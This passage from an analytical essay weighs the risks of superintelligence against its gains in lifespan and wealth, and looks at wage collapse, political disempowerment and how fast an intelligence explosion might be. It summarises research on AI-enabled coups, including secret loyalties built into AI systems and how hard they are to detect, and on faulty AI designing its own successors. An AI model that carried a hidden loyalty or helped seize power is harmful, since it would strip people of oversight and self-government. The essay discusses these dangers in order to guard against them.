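|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 10 | 17% | 45% |
| 20 | 29% | 63% |
| Enough to reach Bostrom's 1,400 | 96% | 99% |

Age hardly matters if the gains are enormous, but it matters a lot if they are the size medicine has delivered before, because Dana is risking four times as many years as Walter for the same gain.

Experts' estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these thresholds. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median forecasts of human extinction from the transition to superintelligence are often around 5 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives a chance of about 50 percent that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. If success adds ten years, a launch at a 5 percent risk would lengthen both Walter's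 and Dana's lives on average, and a launch at 50 percent would shorten both. Between 17 and 45 percent, Walter would gain and Dana would lose.

Dana also loses little by waiting. Ten extra years in old age are worth nearly as much to her if the treatment arrives in 2046 as if it arrives next year, whereas Walter will probably be dead by then. Bostrom's formula gives the same pattern for the full 1,400 years. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 11 years for someone with Dana's life expectancy and about 15 months for someone with Walter's. These figures understate the difference, since very few people die in their thirties.

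Bostrom agrees that interests diverge in this way. He writes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The surgery comparison fits Walter quite well, since he has a heart condition. For Dana, a launch is more like a dangerous operation on a healthy woman to prevent an illness she may get in forty years.

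### Children, and the world going on

Walter may not want to gain ten years for himself by putting his granddaughter at risk. Bostrom accepts that love for grandchildren would make old people more cautious. But younger people love their parents too and might want to hurry for their sake, so he thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out.

They don't have to. Suppose Walter were Dana's father, and each valued the other's years as much as their own. Together they have 62 years left and success would add 20 in total, so both would accept a risk of up to 24 percent. That is 21 points below Walter's limit when he counted only his own years, and 8 points above Dana's. The shared limit is closer to hers because most of the 62 years are hers.

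People may also want the world to go on after them, even if they have no particular child in mind. The simple model leaves this out. It treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 97 percent of people, because each person faces the same odds in both cases. One reader described the second case to Bostrom as a bargain in which 97 percent of humanity would die so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that horrible. The gamble with everyone's lives seems even worse, since it would probably leave nobody alive.

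Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, and that the bargain would leave people with much more unequal lives. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason not to care whether anyone survives.

Even a mild concern for later generations changes the results. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date for people now alive is, by Bostrom's formula, about nine years away, when the risk is still 32 percent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who come later, they could wait nearly 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 percent.

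It isn't clear how many people would make that sacrifice. Bostrom and some of his defenders doubt that ordinary people care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates, public debt and weak action on climate change. His critics reply that people can care much less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to human extinction. The critics' argument is stronger, because the calculation above requires only a small amount of concern.

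### Nobody has agreed to it

Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient signs a consent form before surgery, but a few companies building superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk at once, most of whom have no urgent illness. Häggström grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He doubts that they would, because he expects most people to find even a 1 percent risk of death in 2030 a crazy price for the chance to live to 1,000.

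Delay also affects people without their consent, since some who die during it would have wanted to take the risk of going ahead. But when an 87-year-old dies of heart disease, nobody has decided that he should, and most people think this makes his death different from one caused by a risk that others chose to impose.

Bostrom's more practical answer is that the outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the useful question is which way people should try to nudge them. He may be right, but predicting such a process doesn't justify it. If anything, his prediction gives Dana and Walter another reason to pay attention, because they have different interests in the timing and neither of them is involved in deciding it.

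### Whether the treatments would arrive, and from where

Bostrom argues that poor people have more reason than rich people to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and tend to have fewer years left. This assumes the treatments would reach them. He also notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, so much existing medicine has not reached everyone.

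Suppose Dana had a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment. If it offered 1,400 years, she should still accept a risk of up to 73 percent, because even a tenth of that gain is very large. If it offered ten extra years, the most she should accept would fall from 17 percent to 2 percent. Doubts about access therefore matter much more to someone who expects ordinary medical progress than to someone who expects ageing to be nearly eliminated.

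Medicine may also advance without superintelligence, and some of Bostrom's readers think he should have estimated how likely that is. Suppose ordinary research, helped by AI not much more dangerous than today's, would produce the same treatments twenty years later. Launching now would then protect Dana only from dying before she turns 50. Her chance of that is a few percent, so she should accept no more than about that much risk from launching. Walter would be 95 by the time ordinary research produced the treatments, so launching now would be worth far more to him.

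Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough would be a reason to wait longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people now alive could still expect to be alive then. But in his detailed model, even a drastic fall in death rates lengthens the best pause only moderately, partly because he assumes most safety gains come early and partly because of the 3 percent discount rate.

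### What counts as success

The 1,400 years are an assumption about what superintelligence would do, and no medical evidence supports that number. Bostrom calls it conservative because better technology could also prevent accidents and infections. A sceptic could call it wildly generous because nobody has yet stopped a person from ageing. The model cannot settle this disagreement because the gain is an input that its user has to supply.

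Bostrom rejects the view that seventy or eighty years make a full life and that further centuries would add little. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. So people a little older than Walter seem to value the time they have left, and they may also be reluctant to risk it.

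In the model, either everyone dies or everyone lives longer. Several of Bostrom's readers worry about a third outcome, in which people survive under the permanent domination of an AI or of whoever controls it. One reply is that the powerful would have no economic use for human servants once machines did everything better, but they could still mistreat people for other reasons, such as cruelty or the wish to feel superior. Bostrom's formula requires the quality of life after the launch to be positive, so it cannot represent a future that is worse than death.

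### Longer life compared with more money

AI might also make people richer, but that justifies much less danger. In *The AI Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2024) asks when a society should keep using AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. Jones aims to show what the answer depends on, not to give an exact figure.

In the working-paper version, Jones (2023) starts from a world without advanced AI in which consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. AI raises growth to 10 percent or, in an extreme case, makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Society faces a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

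| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and doubled life expectancy | 95% | 30% | 27% |

The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of well-being, however rich someone already is. When it is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit. Jones finds the results near 1 unappealing because they imply that society should accept almost certain extinction for a chance at unlimited wealth. Much of economics also uses higher values of γ.

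If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only about a 7 percent risk of extinction. More consumption adds little to a rich person's well-being, and she would be risking a lot to get it. Jones estimates that the average American values a year of life at about six times what she consumes in a year. Doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk to 29 percent or more, because extra years and the danger of extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units", and the value of extra years does not level off as the value of extra consumption does.

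Jones's thresholds are far below Bostrom's 97 percent, mainly because he assumes AI would double life expectancy, while Bostrom assumes it would multiply it by 35, and because he discounts the future. They agree that longer life is the strongest reason to accept the danger. Growiec and Prettner are more cautious than either. They find that if well-being has a ceiling and nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to develop such AI at all.

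Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population. He points out that many people would consider extinction worse and would accept less risk than his table allows.

His model also implies that poor people have more reason than rich people to run a risk for higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to someone who has little. Dana could reasonably accept more danger for growth than a wealthy investor would, as long as she received some of the gains.

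## Income and political power: whether the gains would reach most people

Dana could share in the gains from AI if her wages rose, the things she buys got cheaper, she came to own part of what AI produces, or her government passed some of the money on to her. She owns no stock today, so she depends mainly on her wages, which can fall even while an economy booms.

Suppose a country's output is worth 100 and its labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is 50 percent. If AI doubles output to 200 but the labour share drops to 20 percent, workers' total pay falls from 50 to 40, while owners' income rises from 50 to 160. At the new labour share, output would have to reach 250 for workers to earn as much in total as they did at the start.

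Whether the labour share would fall that far depends on what AI does to the demand for human work.

### When automation raises wages and when it lowers them

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, needs far more than adding a column of numbers, which needs almost none. As computers improve, machines can do tasks further up the ranking, and only people can do the rest. The tasks also depend on each other, so more of one is of little use without enough of the others.

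Automation then pushes wages both up and down. If software takes over the rotas and records at Dana's agency, the carers can spend more of each day with clients, which makes an hour of their work more valuable. But the people who used to do the rotas need new jobs, and they compete for the tasks that machines can't do yet. That competition grows as fewer of those tasks remain.

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L the amount of labour. In a simple version of the model, output Y and the wage w are:

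Y = 1 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

w = [Y × (1 − Φ) / L]²

These formulas assume that tasks depend on each other to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). The table gives the results for ten units of capital and one of labour.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
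| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple by the time machines can do 70 percent of the tasks, but the whole gain is gone by 91 percent, even though output never falls. From then on, a worker earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same task. Pay only rises through the first 70 percent, so the wage gains from past automation are weak evidence about how later automation would affect wages.

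More capital postpones the collapse in wages, which is complete when Φ/(1 − Φ) reaches K/L. With twenty units of capital instead of ten, that happens at 95 percent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, the result depends on how quickly the share left to people shrinks. With their illustrative figures, faster automation increases long-run wage growth until that share is shrinking by 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, wages fall to the machine's level and stay there. These percentages are not forecasts, but they show that the same technology can help or hurt workers depending on how quickly it takes over tasks.

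If machines eventually learn to do even the hardest human task, no amount of investment can keep wages from collapsing. When this takes 20 years in Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rise a little and then collapse before the end. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In both cases wages end up nearly two-thirds below where they started, while output goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. Korinek and Suh also simulate a sudden wave of automation that still leaves some tasks to people. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough new capital to make workers scarce again.

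Other versions of the model give different results. If AI also automates research, the resulting improvements in technology raise all incomes, including the wage that workers fall back to. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of this, so it could raise wages as well as undercut them. Scarce land and minerals have the opposite effect. When they account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the machine's level after 25, even if automation is slow enough that wages would otherwise rise forever. Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that society chooses to keep for people, such as priest and judge. Enough of these could keep wages growing. Dana's job may well be one of them, since her clients generally want a human, but she would still be competing with former office workers who had become carers.

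Economists often reply, reasonably, that people will always have work, because machines will be used for what they do best, leaving the rest to people. But that work may not pay enough to live on. If a machine that costs a dollar a day can do someone's job, few employers will pay that person much more. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes the economics writer Matthew Barnett, who guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045.

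The model also assumes that a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. When its wages collapse, this household still gets richer, because its income from machines far exceeds the wages it lost. Dana's household doesn't resemble this one at all. Walter's does slightly, because his workplace pension is partly in shares, though his state pension depends on taxes that come largely from other people's wages.

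### Engels' pause

Wages have lagged far behind output before. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that during the British industrial revolution, between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent against 90 percent.

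Allen's explanation is much like the race that Korinek and Suh describe. The new machines needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce, so profits rose at the expense of wages. Owners reinvested those profits until there was enough capital for wages to grow too. Workers as a class eventually gained, but someone who started work in 1780 had very probably died before wages began to grow.

Historians dispute how long the pause was and even whether it happened. Gregory Clark used different price data and found that real wages grew considerably faster, but Allen rejected his price index. In *Unreal Wages?* (2019), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf looked at workers hired by the year instead of by the day. They concluded that earlier estimates understated workers' incomes in the industrial period because they assumed too short a working year. If they are right, families' incomes kept up with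 economic growth better than Allen thought, but partly because people worked more days. Wars with France and a growing population, as well as machines, held wages down.

The catch-up after 1840 is only partly reassuring. Unlike steam engines, AI that could do nearly everything would leave people with little work that machines couldn't do.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

Some recent American figures may show the start of a similar gap. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. If the share for the whole year is also below half, it will be the first such year since at least 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the labour share differently and put it at 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947 (Crosby,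 *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Corporate profits rose by 9 percent in the same quarter.

The same series stood at 63.9 percent in early 2000, before companies could replace workers with generative AI, so AI cannot have started the decline. It may have sped it up recently, but the labour share alone can't show that, because it also falls when profits rise for other reasons. A lower share also doesn't mean that total pay has fallen. Output growth of 21 percent is enough to offset a fall from 63.9 to 52.8 percent, and American output has grown by far more than that since 2000. The country has not reached the situation in the example of 100 and 200, though its labour share has moved in that direction.

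The evidence on jobs is more closely tied to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which helps workers prepare for AI. The two groups estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

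The jobs are "missing" compared with a trend, so the number depends on which jobs and which trend one chooses. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, reached twice the figure in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by looking at five office-based industries. The November report also names other possible causes, including higher interest rates and the end of a hiring spree during the pandemic. The report's funding may matter too. RAISE US started with help from Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). It's hard to say which way this would bias the result, since AI companies have reasons both to advertise their products' power and to play down the harm.

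Studies of the whole labour market have found a much smaller effect. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), concludes that AI has probably had a small effect on total employment, though it may be partly to blame for new graduates' trouble finding work. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a method that would detect a large disruption to jobs but could miss a small one that is just starting. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) points out that large sectors have often shed jobs in a healthy economy. Job losses are more unusual in the white-collar sectors now under pressure, which have normally been adding jobs.

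Forecasts for the next decade are mixed, even among people who expect a lot of automation. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, suggests that the American economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, many in healthcare and construction. But it estimates that about 11 million people may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70 percent of the projected decline in employment is in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale.

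So far, Dana is better placed than a young accountant. But none of this evidence shows what would happen if AI could do nearly all office work within a few years, because nothing like that has happened yet.

### Cheaper goods, transfers and shared ownership

A lower wage can still buy more if prices fall far enough. Suppose Dana earns 100, pays 40 in rent and spends 60 on everything else. Her pay drops to 80, but AI halves the price of everything except her rent. She has 40 left after rent, which buys what 80 used to, so she is better off. Now suppose her rent also rises to 60, because richer people are competing for the same land. She has 20 left, which buys what 40 used to, a third less than she could buy before. Falling prices therefore help her much less if she rents in a city where nobody can build more homes.

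*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 next year and about 60 cents the year after. This could give Dana legal or medical advice that only rich people can afford now. But replacing people with AI would get cheaper at the same rate, which could hurt her as a worker. The newest and strongest systems can also stay expensive while older abilities become nearly free.

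Redistribution looks affordable in theory. In the example where output doubles to 200, owners receive 160 and workers 40. A tax of about 6 percent on the owners' income would raise enough to give workers back the 10 they had lost. A tax of 37.5 percent would raise enough to double workers' original income, matching the growth in output. Many countries already tax the rich at higher rates than that.

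Drago and Laine doubt that governments could easily pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Governments are already deep in debt, and the two expect growth fast enough to fund the payments only once robots can do physical work as well. People could lose their office jobs years before the money was available. They also worry that a country which taxed its AI companies heavily would fall behind those that didn't. That danger is real but easy to exaggerate, since countries have taxed at very different rates for decades without the low-tax ones outcompeting the rest. A harder problem is that governments have limited power to tax foreign companies. A care worker in a country with no AI companies might lose her job to a foreign system, and her government could barely tax the profits.

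Cash would also do less for Dana than a good job market. Employers who struggle to find staff have to offer better pay and conditions, but someone living on a government payment can bargain only with the government. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants governments to use the revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education.

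If everyone owned a share of the capital, they would all resemble the household in Korinek and Suh's model. Norway comes closest to this. Its government invests the country's oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A 3 percent return would bring in about $9,000 a year for each Norwegian. A similar fund could own shares in AI companies, but a government would have to set it up before the shares became too expensive, and then resist raiding it.

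All of these remedies are technically possible. Apart from falling prices, they need a government that wants to use them.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the power of those in charge, by voting or rebelling. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts, because these make workers more productive. A company that needs scarce skills has a reason to offer good pay.

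If AI did the work, the government would get its money from companies that own AI, land, energy and computers. Building a school would then bring it little in return. Drago and Laine argue that the government would have less reason to pay for the school, even though parents might still want human teachers. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. Rulers who can get their money from those resources often neglect their people.

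The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor dictatorships in the 1970s, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109.

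These examples count partly against the theory, since the same income led to opposite results. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by what rulers think they must do to stay in power. Norway, another exception, was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its people have done extremely well out of it. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. They present Norway as hard to imitate, which is fair for much of the world, but the same research is encouraging for people in established democracies.

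Pensions are another difficulty for the theory that people lose political power once the economy no longer needs their labor. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who vote in large numbers. This suggests that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. The best reply is that pensioners are a minority living among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. If nearly everyone depended on the state, the money would come from a small group of owners who didn't expect to need such support.

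The theory can be checked against government revenue. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of Norway, which gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 percent. By this measure the curse has hardly begun. Taxes on companies brought in 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, so governments still depend mostly on people.

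Even if governments no longer depended on people's work and taxes, they could still have other reasons to serve them. The intelligence curse would do most harm in countries where people have no way to remove their rulers, and much less where elections still work. The effect on Dana would therefore depend mostly on whether her vote could still influence the government once she could no longer threaten to strike or to stop paying tax.

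### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the gains from AI might not reach most people. On its account, economies, governments and cultures have broadly served human interests because they could not run without people, and they need people less as AI takes over producing goods, administering the state and even making entertainment. Losing influence over one of these systems can also weaken people's influence over the others. For example, companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and a public that gets its news and opinions from AI may not object.

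Drago and Laine mainly fear a world run by a few rich people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even those people could eventually lose power. The competitive pressure that Growiec and Prettner describe would push owners and chief executives aside along with everyone else. This could happen without any AI rebelling or anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in a permanent catastrophe for humanity even if AI improved only gradually.

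The argument is persuasive about the direction of the pressure, but less so about how far things would go before people pushed back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. Millions of people who had lost their jobs could still vote, and some would vote to slow the technology down. People could also use AI to protect their interests, for example by finding out how a proposed law would affect them. But they might not act in time, because each step might look harmless, and a country that had automated its army and civil service would find it hard to undo this.

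### A small group seizing power

A group could also take power deliberately. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out decisions, and that these people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

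AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army or government later adopts, and that loyalty might be very hard to detect. A few people could also have sole use of AI that surpasses the best human experts in planning, weapons design and hacking. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely plotters, and that even established democracies would be at risk. Very fast progress in AI would add to the danger if it left one developer far ahead of the others.

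There are good reasons to doubt that someone could use AI to stage a coup. A plotter with brilliant software would still need to control things in the physical world, and armies today consist mostly of people. Rivals within the state would have AI of their own unless one group had got far ahead. If AI developed slowly enough, governments would also have years to require independent checks before putting it in charge of weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend such precautions, including testing systems for hidden loyalties and making sure that no one person can direct them alone. These seem worthwhile even if a coup is very unlikely, because they take little effort compared with the harm a coup would do.

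This danger also weakens the earlier arguments. Votes protect Walter's pension, and fear of unrest may be part of the reason Oman provided clinics, but a ruler with a perfectly loyal automated army would not need to worry about votes or unrest.

### A share for everyone exposed to the risk

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argue that everyone whom the development of superintelligence puts at risk should receive some share of its benefits. Similarly, a factory that poisons a river owes something to the people downstream, whether or not they work there. A company that builds superintelligence puts everyone at risk, so it would owe something to everyone. On this view, Dana's claim to a share rests on the risk she bears, and she would keep it even if her work became worthless.

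Sharing even a small part of the world's output could transform most people's lives. World output is a little over $110 trillion a year. If AI raised it tenfold and governments divided a twentieth of the total equally, each person on Earth would receive about $6,700 a year, several times what hundreds of millions of people live on now.

Sharing the gains would not answer Häggström's complaint that nobody has agreed to the risk, and money would not help people if superintelligence killed them. Somebody would also have to enforce the sharing, because a company or government that promises a share today might feel less bound by the promise once it had become extremely powerful. If Drago and Laine are even partly right, people like Dana would do better to secure their share by law while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes.

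## Whether the explosion itself matters, or only powerful AI

Nearly everything people hope or fear from powerful AI could happen without an intelligence explosion. If AI finds a treatment for a heart condition, it will help patients just as much whether the AI improved suddenly or a little every year. An AI that improved gradually could also kill people. This puts premise 2 of the argument in doubt.

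The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He has grown sceptical that this is the right discussion. Steady progress already leads to superhuman AI within a few years, so it is unclear what an explosion would add, for the economy or for safety. The challenge has four premises:

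1. Steady progress will produce superhuman AI within a few years, with no explosion.
2. Superhuman AI is enough to transform the economy and to endanger people.
3. An explosion would only bring that AI sooner, or make it more capable still.
4. Neither of those would make much difference to the economy or to safety.

If all four are true, Dana and Walter should care about powerful AI and can ignore the argument about feedback loops.

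Recent progress makes the first of Smith's premises believable. He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. But mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so an AI that beats every mathematician might still be bad at running a care agency.

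Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that AI would cause human extinction supports the second premise, because it doesn't depend on speed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which AI passes quickly from human level to far beyond it, but the argument would still work if that took twenty years. The extra time would, however, improve the chance that somebody finds a way to prevent the disaster. That would make a large difference to safety, which is a reason to doubt Smith's last premise.

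The words "steady" and "slow" can also mislead, because someone can reject a sudden explosion and still expect the most disruptive decade in economic history. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the slow takeoff that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects, in which the world economy doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. The economy now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, which no large country has ever kept up for long.

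### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the fullest case that speed matters. They imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

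The speed of an intelligence explosion is a problem because people would go on thinking, arguing and voting at their usual pace. If they sped up as well, only the dates of events would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, thirty years' worth of change would occur in the three years it might take to pass a law. It would be as if a government had begun drafting rules for the internet in 1996 and brought them into force in 2026. Voters who go to the polls every four years would see forty years' worth of change between elections.

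AI has already outpaced lawmakers to some extent, even without an intelligence explosion. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing the law in 2024.

Governments can sometimes act quickly or prepare in advance. They passed enormous relief programmes within weeks when the pandemic began in 2020, and a law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause can work even if nobody foresees what they will build. AI could also help officials draft laws and predict their effects. But voters, parliaments and courts would still have to agree on what to do, and they can't do that ten times faster than they do now.

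Speed also widens the gap between competitors. When everyone moves ten times faster, a three-month lead equals thirty months of progress at the old rate. The best AI models went from little better than guessing on a test of PhD-level science questions in early 2023 to beating experts in about 18 months, well under thirty.

Faster progress also widens the gap in ability between developers. If AI ability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead of its rivals has AI that is 19 percent more capable. If ability doubles ten times as often, about every five weeks, the same three-month lead makes its AI nearly six times as capable, even though its rivals are following the same path. A small group hoping to seize power would want a lead that large. Rivals can shrink the lead by copying or stealing the leader's methods. Still, a country or company that could hope to close a 19 percent gap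 may have to accept whatever the leader decides if the gap is nearly sixfold.

### How much of the speed comes from the feedback loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse's own arithmetic partly supports Smith, because it reaches a century in a decade without any feedback loop in AI research.

In their simple model, that much progress requires total research effort, by people and machines together, to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or a little less than doubling every year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Ten times the effort doesn't bring ten times the progress, because discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones, and extra researchers often duplicate each other's work.

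MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that AI has matched human researchers. In their cautious scenario, companies can no longer make training runs bigger, and no feedback loop starts. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, because programs become more efficient and companies add computers to run them. Over a decade, that amounts to about ten-million-fold growth, which is far more than enough. In the fast scenario, which includes the feedback loop, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. They think there is roughly an even chance that such a loop would accelerate AI progress.

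The weak point is the step from research effort to technology. Millions of AI researchers can't make a two-year drug trial finish in two months. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten-thousand-fold growth instead, but that allowance is a guess. They also average progress across all fields, so what they count as a century's progress could come from rapid advances in mathematics and computer science with none in medicine, which wouldn't help Walter.

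The pace of change strains laws and elections, and an explosion is only one way to reach a dangerous pace. Many people already seem to worry about pace. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and people could give that answer without having any view about feedback loops.

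### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

One could reply that if an explosion produced AI far wiser than any government adviser, that AI could help solve the problems the explosion caused, so people could leave the hard questions until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in spending a fortune today searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster.

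Other problems would arrive before better AI could help with them. Someone could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the better AI that everyone else was counting on. Treaties take years to negotiate, and because leaders serve terms of several years, the people in charge when an explosion begins will probably be in charge for most of it.

Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the gains to a 20 percent chance of all of them. The two are worth the same on average, but the gamble leaves the country with nothing four times out of five. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Slower progress would give the two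 countries more time to strike the bargain before either has won.

Speed matters most for correcting mistakes. Suppose a company trains a new generation of AI every year and needs six months to discover a dangerous fault. It can fix the fault before training the next generation. If it trains generations ten times as often, about every five weeks, it will have trained about five more by the time it discovers the fault.

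The feedback loop would make this worse. If AI systems built their successors, the faulty system would help design the next one, which would help design the one after that. People would also have fewer chances to notice anything wrong, because they would no longer be doing the work themselves. This is the best answer to Smith, since equally fast progress under human direction would not add these problems.

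A fast transition would be safer where the danger depends on how long a situation lasts, as in a tense stand-off between two armed rivals. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in each year of the transition, the total risk is nearly 10 percent over ten years but only 1 percent over one year. A fast transition would not reduce the dangers that come with each new invention, such as an engineered virus, because it would contain just as many inventions and leave people less time to deal with each of them.

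MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress is worse overall. They even suggest improving AI software sooner, so that less room for sudden improvement remains when AI takes over the research. Anyone who thinks the peak speed is the main danger has to take that idea seriously, though it sounds like an odd way to slow things down. It would be a gamble, because people would have less time to prepare before the explosion, and the explosion might not be gentler.

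### From the laboratory to daily life

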